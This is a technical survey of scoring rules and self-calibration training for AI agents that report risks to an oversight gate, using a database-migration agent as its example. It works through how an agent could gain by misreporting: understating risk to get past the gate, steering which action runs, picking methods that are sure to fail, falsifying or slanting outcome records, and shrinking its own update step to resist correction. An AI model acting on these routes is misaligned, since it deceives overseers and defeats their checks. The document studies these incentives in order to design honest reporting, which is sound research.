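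That reward is decision regret in another form, with B = 1 and C = 9. It needs no outcomes for blocked actions, though the Brier part still does. It doesn't contradict the trilemma, because the honest agent still gives up some autonomy. Keeping a score proper is impossible when the bonus depends on the report alone, but this bonus also depends on what happens. Lovén and Tarkoma trace the basic model to earlier work by Boutilier, who looked for payments that would cancel an expert's stake in the decision.

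Cancelling the stake works only if the charge for harm is realistic. If an agent gets full credit for a finished migration but its developer discovers only a third of the data losses, the agent expects to lose 3 per loss instead of 9. It then gains from permission to act at any risk below 25%.

### Commitment and role separation

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies that take away some of the agent's autonomy to keep its reports honest. In one, called commitment, the developer decides in advance which actions the agent may take in which situations. The agent hands everything else to a trusted person or a stronger system, and a verifier blocks any departure from the agreed policy, including false reports. If that person or system is competent, the tasks handed over still get done.

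This assumes most of what a developer would like to prove. The agent's payoff gives it no reason to follow the policy, and a verifier that could recognise a false report would make the report largely unnecessary. The advance list is the useful part, because a rule such as "no change to a live table without a fresh backup" doesn't depend on the agent's risk estimate, so the agent gains nothing by distorting that estimate.

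Under role separation, one part of the system acts and a separate critic reports the risk. The developer trains the critic only on the Brier score, so the critic gains nothing when an action is approved. Honest reporting is then its best policy even without enforcement, which makes this the more robust remedy in theory. The gate drops the actions it blocks, so the system loses the value of those tasks.

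The critic has to know what the actor knows. If it relies on the actor's description of the migration, the actor has a reason to make that description reassuring, so the actor's stake in the decision can still bias the critic's estimate. The critic also has to be more accurate than its calibration score might suggest. Lovén and colleagues show that when a critic's estimates contain random error, the share of dangerous actions it approves grows in proportion to the error, while its calibration loss grows with the error squared, so halving the error cuts the calibration loss by three quarters but the wrong approvals only by about half.

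### How much a wrong report can cost

A score can limit the loss from wrong decisions even if the reports aren't perfect. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. The small model should hand over the task when its chance of success is too low to justify continuing. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra loss from acting on a wrong estimate of that chance, and the same argument works for a gate with losses B and C.

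Let the threshold be t = B/(B + C), and suppose the agent's information supports p but the gate receives r. The decision changes only if t lies between them. The wrong decision then costs (B + C) × |p − t| more than the right one on average, and |p − t| can't be larger than |p − r|. Averaged over many actions,

extra cost ≤ (B + C) × average of |r − p| ≤ (B + C) × √(excess Brier score).

The excess Brier score is the average of (r − p)², so the bound covers lies and mistakes alike.

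Because the bound contains a square root, a small increase in Brier penalty can accompany a large increase in average loss. In the earlier example, the agent believes the risk is 20% but reports just under 10% to a gate at 10%, with C = 9 and B = 1. Its Brier penalty rises by only 0.01, but the average loss from letting the migration through is 1.0 higher than from blocking it, which is the most the bound allows.

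A low expected calibration error (ECE) gives no such guarantee. In the batch of 1,000 migrations, constant reports of 5% have an ECE of 0 and an excess Brier score of 0.0144, so the bound allows an extra cost of up to 1.2 per migration. The actual extra cost is 0.31, all of it from the 100 dangerous migrations that the gate lets through. Shaikh concludes that, in general, a large ECE proves there is a problem but a small one doesn't rule one out.

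The bound also requires the system to escalate at the level of risk where escalation becomes worthwhile. In Shaikh's counterexample, translated into risk, that level is 25%, but the system escalates only at 50%. If the belief is 51% and the estimate is 49%, they differ by only 0.02, but the system doesn't escalate. That wrong decision adds a loss of 0.26, mostly because the threshold is badly placed.

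In a simulation, Shaikh made some failing tasks produce the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failures did this, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the small model looked confident on tasks it should have handed over.

A small test on real models used 257 programming tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62.3% of them and a 7-billion-parameter model solved 80.9%. Escalating to the larger model whenever the estimated chance of success fell below 50% gave the pair an accuracy of 74.7%, with 37% of tasks going to the larger model. The pair generated about as much text as the small model alone, but text from the larger model takes more computation to produce, so comparing amounts of text overstates the saving. The test didn't vary calibration, so it doesn't check the bound directly. The estimates came from a separate statistical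 model that used the small model's word probabilities. The small model never reported a risk itself, so the test doesn't show whether it would have reported one honestly.

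## When the agent affects which outcome is seen

When a gate blocks the migration, nobody finds out whether it would have lost data, so the formula has no Y to compare with the report. The agent's report may also change how carefully people run the migration, or the agent may choose the method or even decide what counts as a loss. The proof that a formula is strictly proper treats p as fixed and assumes that someone always records Y, so it doesn't cover these cases.

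### Blocked actions have no outcome

The easiest way to handle a blocked action is to give it a score of zero. The effect of that zero depends on whether the formula is a penalty or a reward, so it isn't neutral. The table shows expected scores with a gate at 10%. The last column replaces the zero with a fixed charge, explained below.

| Belief | Report | Result | Penalty (r − Y)², zero if blocked | Reward 1 − (r − Y)², zero if blocked | Penalty (r − Y)², 0.09 if blocked |
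|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 (honest) | runs | 0.0475 | 0.9525 | 0.0475 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 or more | blocked | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 (honest) | blocked | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | just under 0.10 | runs | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Under the penalty, the zero for a blocked action is the best possible score, so an agent that believes the risk is 5% does best to overstate it and get blocked. Under the reward, zero is worse than almost anything the agent can earn by running, so an agent that believes the risk is 20% does best to understate it. Even an agent that is certain of data loss expects 0.19 if it reports just under 10%. The two formulas differ only by a constant of 1, which doesn't affect incentives when every action runs. Here the agent receives the constant only if the action runs, so the constant rewards it for reporting a risk low enough to avoid being blocked.

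The right constant removes both incentives. If the gate is at g, below one half, the developer can charge g(1 − g) for every blocked action, which is 0.09 for a gate at 10%. An agent with a belief below g then expects a smaller penalty from running honestly than from a block. An agent with a belief p above g could get through by reporting just under g, but its expected penalty would be

g(1 − g) + (1 − 2g)(p − g),

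which is more than the charge for a block. With the log score, the charge for a 10% gate is 0.325. In both cases it equals the expected penalty of an honest agent whose belief is exactly at the gate. This works only if the agent gains nothing else from permission to act.

The fixed charge makes the formula proper, but not strictly proper. Reports of 20% and 90% both lead to a block and a charge of 0.09, so the agent has no reason to tell a person reviewing the blocked migration which of the two is right.

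### Forecasts that choose between actions

The problem is worse when the developer uses the agent's reports to choose which of several actions to run. Suppose there are two ways to rescue a damaged table, with failure risks of 50% and 75%. The developer runs the one with the lower reported risk and applies the Brier penalty to that report. An honest agent expects a penalty of 0.25. If the agent reports 80% for the better method and an honest 75% for the worse one, the developer runs the worse one and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. The false report is never tested because the better method is never run. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a version of this example adapted from Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed the problem formally in 2010.

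Paying an agent for improving on an earlier estimate has a similar flaw. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe an investor who will choose solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The earlier estimate put the chance of profit at two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this honestly, the investor chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved on the wind estimate. If she falsely says wind has no chance, the investor chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar estimate.

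Chen and colleagues prove that a score independent of the decision strategy can be strictly proper only if every action has some chance of being run. If an action has no chance of being run, two agents who disagree only about that action have the same expected score for every report, so the same report is best for both, and it can't be honest for both. Conversely, any decision method that gives every action some chance can be made strictly proper by dividing the score by the probability of the action that was run.

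Let q(r) be the probability that the gate lets the migration run after a report of r. The agent's penalty is (r − Y)²/q(r) if the migration runs and zero otherwise. The two factors of q(r) cancel in the expected penalty, which is therefore the ordinary Brier penalty, p(1 − p) + (r − p)², however q depends on r. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and questions less likely to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

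*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses these weighted scores to train agents that advise on which action to take. To also cover deterministic decisions, it sets the score to zero for actions that had no chance of being chosen, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed.

This repair requires the developer to sometimes run an action that the agent has correctly called dangerous. Suppose the gate lets through 1% of the migrations it would otherwise block. Among 1,000 migrations with a 41% risk of data loss, about ten run and four lose data. The scores are also noisy. An honest agent gets 0 in 99% of cases and either 16.8 or 34.8 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 29 times what it would be if every migration ran. Making the random runs rarer prevents more losses but adds more noise. Randomising also leaves in place any reward the agent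 gets from the task itself, which is why Lovén and colleagues say this repair is unavailable for their gated agent.

Deliberately running an action is hard to justify if the harm could be irreversible. The developer can instead run the blocked migration on a copy of the database. If the developer does this for every blocked migration and the copy behaves like the original, every report has an outcome and the ordinary Brier score works again.

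Two other repairs target the reason that steering pays. An agent that can influence the choice of action gains by steering towards one with a small p(1 − p), the uncertainty term in the expected Brier penalty. Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of that term. If n comparable runs had the same report r and a share h of them caused harm, the penalty is

(h − r)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

Its average is exactly (r − p)², so an honest agent expects zero whichever action runs, even if a gate blocks the action. The method needs at least two outcomes for each kind of action that runs, and it gives the agent no incentive to be honest about actions that never run.

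*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition instead. Two agents report on the same actions, and each one's score is its own penalty minus the other's. The uncertainty term appears in both penalties and cancels. If both agents know the true risks and one reports honestly, the other can't gain by steering the decision. In a toy environment, training on such a zero-sum objective made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation that agents had already learned. But the simple cancellation depends on both agents having the same information. In the solar example, the expert gained from steering because the earlier estimate was wrong.

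### When the report changes the risk

Reporting a high risk often leads someone to take more care, which lowers the risk. Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences the event it predicts. Suppose a report of 10% or more prompts a person to check the script, which cuts the risk of data loss from 20% to 2%. No number is then an honest report, because the risk is 2% if the agent reports 10% or more and 20% if it reports less. The agent minimizes its expected Brier penalty by reporting 10%, the lowest number that prompts the check.

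Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that prompts measures to prevent them. They recommend asking for conditional forecasts. The migration agent would report a 20% risk without a check and a 2% risk with one, and both reports can be honest. But the developer sees only one of the two outcomes for each migration, so the scoring problem from the previous section returns. To test both reports, the developer has to choose partly at random which migrations to check.

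If care increases gradually with the reported risk, an honest report exists, but it usually doesn't minimize the agent's expected penalty. Suppose the risk is 12.5% after a report of zero and falls by a quarter of a percentage point for each percentage point of reported risk. A report of 10% is honest because it leads to a risk of 10%. But the agent minimizes its expected Brier penalty by reporting 16.7%, which lowers the risk to 8.3%. This report is twice the actual risk, yet it reduces the expected penalty from 0.090 to 0.083.

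The general formula is short. Let h be the honest report and s the slope, meaning the change in actual risk for each unit of reported risk. For slopes below one half, the best report is

r = h − s(½ − h)/(1 − 2s),

cut off at 0 and 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives this for positive slopes, where a prediction tends to make itself come true. A migration could have a positive slope if a high report made an operator panic and interrupt the run halfway. With a 5% honest report, a slope of 0.05 moves the best report to 2.5%, and a slope of 0.1 moves it to zero.

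Whether the slope is positive or negative, the agent gains by making the outcome more predictable. If harm is less likely than not, the agent gains by making it rarer, so the false report improves safety. But the agent has an incentive to make harm more certain if it is already more likely than not. With an honest report of 90% and the same slope of −1/4, the agent does best to report 83%, which reduces the care people take and raises the risk to 92%.

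Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. For any smooth, strictly proper score and a reasonable range of random relationships between report and outcome, the best report between 0 and 1 is almost never honest. They also show that under the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting risk is at most half the size of the slope, or 12.5 percentage points for a slope of a quarter. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

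For yes-or-no harms, a designer can make the gap as small as they like by choosing a score whose weight changes exponentially with the reported risk. To keep the gap within one percentage point for slopes up to a quarter, the weight can fall by a factor of 12 for every ten points of reported risk. A mistake near 5% then counts about 270,000 times as much as the same mistake near 55%, which would make training at high risks almost impossible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such an accuracy guarantee varies exponentially. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

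Chan considers audits that fine the agent for the distance between its report and the true probability. If the fine is as large as the (r − p)² term of the Brier penalty, the report of 2.5% in the example above rises to 3.8%. No finite fine brings it to 5%. Setting the fine also requires knowing the true probability, and Chan doubts that there is a clear way to fine an algorithm.

Changing how the signal is used may be easier than changing the formula. A stored estimate updated by r ← r + η(Y − r) settles where the report equals the risk that results from it, which is the honest 10% in the example. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as improving the prediction while treating the outcome probabilities as given, then repeating with the new probabilities. Reinforcement learning on the Brier score reinforces any report that led to a good score, even if it did so by changing the outcome,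 so it tends towards 16.7%. With the sudden 10% threshold, where no honest report exists, the stored estimate hovers around the threshold.

### When the agent picks the action

An agent that chooses its own method can make its predictions accurate by choosing a method that is sure to fail. Suppose one method succeeds with probability s, and the only score is the Brier penalty. An honest agent expects a penalty of s(1 − s), which is 0.0475 for a method that works 95% of the time and zero for one that never works. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), give a version with many possible outcomes, where an expert scored on accuracy always recommends a certain bad result over an uncertain better one. (A later section describes experiments in which models learned to fail predictably.)

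A reward for success can remove this incentive if it is large enough. Let λ be the reward for success. An honest agent's expected payoff is

λs − s(1 − s) = s² + (λ − 1)s.

The slope of this payoff is 2s + λ − 1, which is never negative if λ is at least 1. So 1 is the smallest reward for which a higher chance of success always means a higher expected payoff. With a smaller reward, a method that is certain to fail has a higher expected payoff than any method whose chance of success is between 0 and 1 − λ. The table gives the expected payoff for honest reports.

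| Chance of success | Brier, no reward | Brier, reward 0.5 | Brier, reward 1 | Log score, reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The threshold depends on the scale of the penalty, so Brier's original doubled version needs a reward of 2. No finite reward is enough for the log score, because the slope of its expected penalty grows without limit as the chance of success approaches zero. With a reward of 1, an agent under the log score prefers certain failure to any method that works less than about 65% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the bounded Brier score for training. A larger reward still helps a lot in practice, since with a reward of 10 the agent prefers certain failure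 only to methods that work less than about once in 8,000 attempts.

Published training schemes such as *Beyond Binary Rewards* combine the Brier score with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging a reward over all possible levels of risk tolerance. If c is the stated confidence, the model receives 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the model honestly reports its probability s of being right, its expected reward is s², which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

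This argument assumes that the agent has the same information when it picks a method as when it reports the risk. Suppose method A works 60% of the time. Method B works 90% of the time on half of all databases and 10% of the time on the other half, and the agent can tell from an early log entry which kind it has before it reports. B works only 50% of the time overall, but with a reward of 1 the agent expects 0.41 from B and 0.36 from A, so it chooses the worse method because it can predict the result better. The reward would have to be above 1.5 for the agent to choose A, and the required reward grows without limit as the difference between the methods' overall success rates shrinks.

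Boeken and colleagues have a rule that can help here. If the best method's expected value always exceeds that of the others by more than a known amount Δ, and both value and accuracy are scored from 0 to 1, the developer can multiply the accuracy score by Δ before adding it. Accuracy then can't outweigh the difference between a better method and a worse one. For Δ = 0.05, success counts 20 times as much as the largest possible Brier penalty. But honest reporting then makes up only a small part of the reward, so training may improve it slowly.

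Actions often have more possible outcomes than success and failure. A migration, for example, can finish quickly, finish late or lose some data. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a score always favours the action with the highest expected value, it can strictly reward the agent only for predicting that expected value, not for predicting other details of the action's results. Suppose two methods have the same expected value but one has more predictable results. A reward for predicting the details would favour the more predictable method, even if its expected value were slightly lower.

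Their solution is to let the agent buy shares in the outcome at a rising price. In a simple version, m shares cost m²/2 and each pays v, the value of the outcome. The agent's payoff is mv − m²/2, so it does best by setting m equal to the value it expects. This reveals the expected value, and owning shares gives the agent a reason to choose the best action. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the payoff is half the sum of the Brier reward and a one-point bonus for success. But if the outcome can take more than two values, the developer can't infer the probability of data loss from the number of shares, and that may be what the developer wanted to know.

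### When the agent controls the evidence

A strictly proper score rewards an agent for predicting the recorded outcome, which may differ from the real one. If the agent itself judges whether a migration lost data, it can get a perfect score by reporting zero risk and recording "no loss" every time, whichever scoring rule is used.

An agent can gain by underreporting risk even if it doesn't control every record. Suppose the system detects only a third of data losses and records the rest as successes. An agent with a true risk of 5% then does best to report 1.7%, and a calibration check against the same records would show no error. Missing records have a similar effect. If half of all data losses also destroy the log, and the developer drops runs without a log, the best report falls from 5% to 2.6%, just as it would if the penalty for missed harm were halved.

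An agent can benefit from misreporting risk without falsifying any clear outcome if it also judges the unclear ones. Suppose one migration in ten ends ambiguously, and the agent tends to judge those cases in line with its earlier report, so that after reporting a risk of r it records a loss with probability r. The recorded risk is then 0.1r + 0.9p, which is Chan's model with a slope of 0.1. Under the Brier score, an agent that believes the risk is 5% does best to report zero.

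Lovén and colleagues cite a proof by Lang and others (2024) that training on human feedback can produce policies that deceptively inflate their apparent performance when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They also mention peer prediction, which scores reports against other agents' reports when no verifiable outcome exists. For data loss, a more direct solution is to count and compare the records before and after the migration with a separate program whose results the agent can't edit.

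An agent that can modify itself could also weaken the effect of accurate feedback. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that such an agent may have an incentive to become less sensitive to correction if corrections interfere with its other rewards. It could also change how it assigns blame for a bad outcome, or lose the ability to represent the lesson. Guarantees about regret in online learning assume a fixed update rule, so they don't apply to an agent that can change its own.

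An agent could keep its stored risk estimate too low by changing only the step size of the updates. Suppose the estimate starts at 1% and the true risk is 5%. With a step size of 0.1, the expected estimate is almost exactly 5% after 100 migrations. If the agent cuts the step size to 0.001, the expected estimate is only 1.4%, even though the system has recorded every outcome correctly and applied every update. Wang and colleagues support their argument with a small synthetic study, not with evidence from deployed agents. They propose, among other things, testing whether a batch of corrections still changes the system. For the migration agent, a developer could feed a copy of the estimator a series of known data losses and check that its risk estimate rises as much as it would under the original update rule.

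## Published self-calibration schemes put to the test

Several schemes published in 2026 train or control agents with signals called "calibration", "surprise" or "regret". The expected-score test applies only if the signal compares a stated belief with an outcome, and many of these signals don't. Other schemes ask the agent for a plain yes or no, so it helps to first work out how much such an answer can reveal.

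### What a yes-or-no answer can reveal

Suppose the agent predicts "success" or "failure", and a table sets its payoff for each combination of prediction and outcome. Let G be what it gains by having said "success" rather than "failure" when the action succeeds. Let F be what it gains by having said "failure" rather than "success" when the action fails. If both are positive, the sum works out as it did for the decision regret of a gate, and the agent does best to say "failure" when it believes the risk of failure is above

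G/(F + G).

The answer can therefore show at most which side of that threshold the agent's belief is on. If F and G are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the migration agent does best to say "success" whether it believes the risk is 5% or 49%. If F and G have opposite signs, the same answer is best whatever the agent believes.

*Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) trains agents to turn questions into database queries using RefGRPO, a method built around a table of this kind. The agent writes a query, sees the result or an error message, and then states whether its answer is correct. In one version it can revise the query for up to six turns, and its last statement counts. The training program checks whether the answer is right, but the agent doesn't see the outcome of that check. The reward is 1 for a right answer, plus a bonus α if the statement matches the outcome. Zhu sets α to 0.1 for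 the first two thirds of training and to 0 after that.

| Statement | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1.1 | 0 |
| "Wrong" | 1 | 0.1 |

Here F and G are both 0.1, so the threshold is a 50% risk of being wrong. A larger α strengthens the incentive but doesn't change the threshold, and with α = 0 the statement has no effect on the reward. The bonus also gives the agent no reason to fail on purpose. An agent with a chance s of being right can expect a reward of at most s plus α times the larger of s and 1 − s, which rises with s as long as α is below 1.

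Zhu's main measure of success, the ChowScore, has a different threshold from the training bonus. It gives 1 for a right answer that the agent calls correct, 0 for a wrong answer that it calls correct, and 0.1 for any answer that it calls wrong. Calling an answer wrong raises the expected score only if the risk is above 90%. For an answer with a 70% risk, the training bonus favours "wrong", but the ChowScore averages 0.3 for "correct" and 0.1 for "wrong", so an agent that does what the bonus rewards can lower its ChowScore. Zhu also tried other values for the 0.1 credit. With a credit of 0.5, where the two thresholds agree, RefGRPO still beat training on outcomes alone by 1.9 points.

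The main results are averages over five benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model in the multi-turn version. Compared with training on outcomes alone, RefGRPO raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.5% and the ChowScore from 73.0% to 76.5%. Of the answers the agent called wrong, the share that were actually correct fell from 44.4% to 7.7%.

Almost all of that improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Among the answers that the agent called correct, the share that were actually wrong barely changed, from 22.8% to 22.4%. The published averages also imply that the RefGRPO agent called only about 1.6% of its answers wrong, although 23.5% were. It caught about 6% of its errors, compared with about 16% for the agent trained on outcomes alone. So it raised fewer false alarms partly because it called far fewer answers wrong, whether they were or not. A 50% threshold allows this because, if an agent is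 wrong a quarter of the time and can't tell which answers are wrong, it does best by calling them all correct. The single-turn results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model are better, because false alarms almost disappeared while the share of errors caught stayed at roughly 30%.

In the single-turn version, training on outcomes alone favors neither "correct" nor "wrong" statements on average. The agent makes its statement after its only query, so the statement can't change the outcome, and both statements have the same expected reward. Zhu argues that this training damages the statements, because an honest "wrong" comes with a failed attempt and training discourages everything in a failed attempt. But training also discourages a false "correct" in a failed attempt. Zhu did find that mistaken "wrong" statements became more common during outcome-only training, but noise or side effects of updating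 a shared network could explain this.

In a further experiment, Zhu replaced the outcome reward with the agent's own verdict on its answers, and trained only the answers, not the verdicts. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% for an agent first trained with RefGRPO, and from 68.3% to 68.8% for one first trained on outcomes alone. The second agent soon called almost every answer correct, which left it nothing to learn from. The RefGRPO agent called about 83% of its answers correct, which still overstates its success.

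The agent makes all these statements after its query has run, in time to withhold a bad answer but too late to stop a migration.

### Surprise as a training weight

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, ask for the prediction before the model sees any feedback. Once the model has chosen an action, a second prompt asks the same model whether the action will succeed, will fail or is uncertain. A verifier or another model then judges the result. Each definite prediction falls into one of four cells:

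| Prediction | Action succeeded | Action failed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | confident success | overconfident failure |
| Failure | underconfident success | aware failure |

Surprise is 1 for an overconfident failure or an underconfident success, and 0 otherwise. Training multiplies the ordinary loss for each attempt by 1 + α × surprise. With the default α = 1, a surprising attempt counts twice as much as an expected one.

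The agent gets no reward for the prediction itself, and no training update acts on it directly, so there is no best prediction. The formula would be a bad reward because it would favor predicting failure. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure −1. With α = 1, an agent that predicts success gets 1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, while an agent that predicts failure gets 2 and −1, one point more in each case.

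An indirect route remains, because the same network makes the predictions and chooses the actions. If two actions are equally likely to succeed, training more strongly reinforces the one the model expects to fail. When Zhang and colleagues raised α to 2 in a multi-turn task trained with GRPO, the predictions collapsed towards a constant "failure". The weighted payoffs favour that answer, but the experiment doesn't establish what caused the collapse.

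Zhang and colleagues argue that the weighting should improve calibration, because surprising attempts add an extra loss that training tries to reduce. They offer this argument as motivation and say it isn't a guarantee. The argument works only if the extra loss is never negative, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the loss on a success is negative, so a model can reduce the total loss by having more underconfident successes.

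They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Late in training, among attempts at science questions that the model predicted would succeed, 34.2% failed under the base method and 20.9% failed with the surprise weight at α = 0.5. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. Giving the extra weight to random attempts instead left the failure rate at 33.3%, so the choice of attempts matters. But giving it to every failed attempt, without using the model's predictions, lowered the rate to 25.0%, which is most of the reduction.

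It isn't clear how much of this is better self-knowledge. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the model rarely predicted failure at any stage. The failure rate among predicted successes is then close to the overall failure rate, and it falls whenever the model gets better at the task.

In the multi-turn task, where the model acts as a personal assistant, the problem was the opposite, and the model predicted failure for many attempts that succeeded. The share of correct predictions rose from 83.5% to 87.8% with GRPO at α = 1, and from 62.8% to 86.3% at α = 0.5 with distillation as the base method, which trains a model to imitate a better-informed version of itself. But the collapsed predictor, which almost always predicted failure, was right 84.0% of the time, so such figures are best compared with the score for a constant answer.

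The surprise rate counts wrong predictions, so the threshold between predicting "success" and "failure" is 50%. The formula for surprise covers only these two answers, and Zhang and colleagues treat "uncertain" as a neutral class. If neutral answers never count as surprising, a model could reduce its surprise rate to zero by always answering "uncertain".

### Grading its own actions afterwards

In MISE, a scheme for agents that play text games, the self-assessment comes even later. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, have the agent finish a run, such as finding ingredients and cooking a meal, and then label each of its actions good or bad with the whole record in view. The labels supplement the game's own points, which are rare. To stop the agent from praising useless actions,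 a second reward compares the labels with the game score:

2 × clip(1.2 − 2|e − v|, 0, 1) − 1.

Here v is the share of the maximum score that the agent achieved, e is its self-evaluation, and "clip" limits the expression to between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 when v and e differ by at most 0.1, then falls linearly to −1 at a difference of 0.6 and stays there for larger differences.

The definition of e is unclear. The printed formula averages labels worth 1 or −1, which gives a number between −1 and 1, but Yao and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1 and elsewhere call it the rate of positive evaluations. If an agent calls seven of ten actions good, the rate is 0.7 and the average is 0.4. With a game score of 0.7, the reward is 1 if e is the rate and 0.2 if e is the average. The rest of this analysis uses the rate.

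Apart from the limits, this is the absolute gap, which DCPO also uses. If the run can only succeed or fail and we treat 1 − e as a risk report, an agent that believes the risk is below 50% expects the same reward for any report from 0 to 10% and less for any higher report. An agent that believes the risk is 30% expects a reward of −0.16 if it reports 30% and 0.40 if it reports 10% or less. The migration agent could honestly report 5%, but it would expect the same reward for reporting zero.

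An agent that grades a finished run may already know the result. In that case, a bigger flaw is that the formula compares the share of actions labelled good with the share of points earned, which are different quantities. Suppose an agent completes the task in ten actions, of which five were useful. If it labels them accurately, the gap is 0.5 and the reward is −0.6. If it labels nine of them good, the reward is 1. The formula therefore rewards overly favourable labels after a success and overly harsh ones after a run in which sensible actions earned no points.

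The full objective adds half of each label's value to the calibration reward. If the training program applied that whole sum to the labelling step, changing one label from bad to good in a run of n actions would add 1 to the label term and lower the calibration reward by at most 4/n. Labelling every action good would therefore earn the most reward in any run of more than four actions. Yao and colleagues describe the calibration reward as acting on the self-evaluation and not on the choice of actions, which suggests that they kept the two separate, but the objective doesn't show how.

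The scheme still helped. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cooking game. The label accuracy comes from 764 actions that the researchers labelled by hand.

| Training | Task completion, test games | Accuracy of good/bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 67.3% |
| Game points only | 24.5% | 68.1% |
| Points and self-labels | 25.6% | 65.9% |
| Points, self-labels and calibration reward | 28.9% | 72.3% |

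The model tended to rate checking its inventory as good, which encouraged it to check more often. The calibration reward also reduced this effect. Without the reward, these checks grew from 8.5% to 24.3% of the model's actions, and with it they reached only 14.3%. A formula can correct a large bias like this one without rewarding exact honesty, because it only has to bring the overall level of praise closer to the results.

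### Ranking without probabilities

CAPO, a method for training models on mathematics problems, has the most careful theory of the six schemes, but the theory is about a different property. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, never ask the model to state a probability. They take its confidence in an answer to be the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each word, or part of a word, in that answer. The model answers each question several times, and the program compares right answers with wrong answers to the same question. If d is the right answer's confidence minus the wrong answer's, the loss for the pair is

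ln(1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where τ is 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the model. The loss is small when the model is clearly more confident in the right answer.

Wang and colleagues prove that GRPO, which rewards only correctness, in effect uses the loss −d, where d is a pair's gap. That loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If one model has gaps of 10 and −1 on two pairs and another has gaps of 1 on both, the first has the lower average loss, −4.5 against −1, even though it ranks one pair the wrong way round. With the logarithmic loss and τ = 1, the averages are about 0.66 and 0.31, so the second model does better.

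In this theory, a loss is "consistent" if minimizing it also minimizes the ranking error. The accompanying "regret bound" limits how far the ranking error can be above its minimum. For the basic form of the loss, the limit is 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) times how far the loss is above its own minimum. This regret is a property of the training objective, not a signal that an agent receives after acting. The bound also assumes that each answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, which fits mathematics but not a migration that loses data 5% of the time.

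The loss can't make confidence match a frequency, because it depends only on differences in confidence between answers to the same question. Adding the same amount to the confidence of every answer leaves the loss unchanged. A model trained this way on migration scripts could learn which of eight scripts for one database is safest, but the loss wouldn't train it to be less confident about scripts for a dangerous database than about scripts for a routine one.

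The ranking improved a lot. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the AUROC within questions was 0.78 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (0.63 after GRPO) and 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model (0.54 after GRPO). Accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. Using confidence to choose among several answers raised accuracy on two years of AIME problems by five percentage points for both models.

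To keep training stable, Wang and colleagues discard wrong answers that were very plausible under the original model, on the grounds that the reasoning was probably almost right. They also discard right answers that were implausible under it, as lucky guesses. Accuracy stalled or fell without this filter. But the filter would worry a designer of risk reports, because the discarded wrong answers include the confident mistakes that are most important for a risk report to catch.

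### Agreement with a risk filter

The calibration score in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* compares two decisions, with no probability or market outcome involved. The agent proposes what share of its money to put into each asset, and a separate risk layer cuts positions that break its limits. The gap is the sum of all the changes that the risk layer makes, ignoring their signs. The score is

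1 − min(1, gap / max(1, intended exposure)),

where the intended exposure is the total size of the proposed positions. If an agent proposes positions worth 140% of its money and the risk layer halves them, the score is 0.5. If it had proposed the smaller positions in the first place, the score would be 1. An agent that proposes nothing also gets 1. The best behaviour is therefore to guess what the filter will allow, whatever the agent believes about the market.

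The agent doesn't train on this score. It reads a memory of recent cuts, rejected orders and failures, and the score measures whether its proposals move closer to the limits. In a test of five leading models over 52 weekly decisions, every model's score rose between the first and last quarter of the run. For example, GPT-5.5 went from 0.567 to 0.702 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.511 to 0.674.

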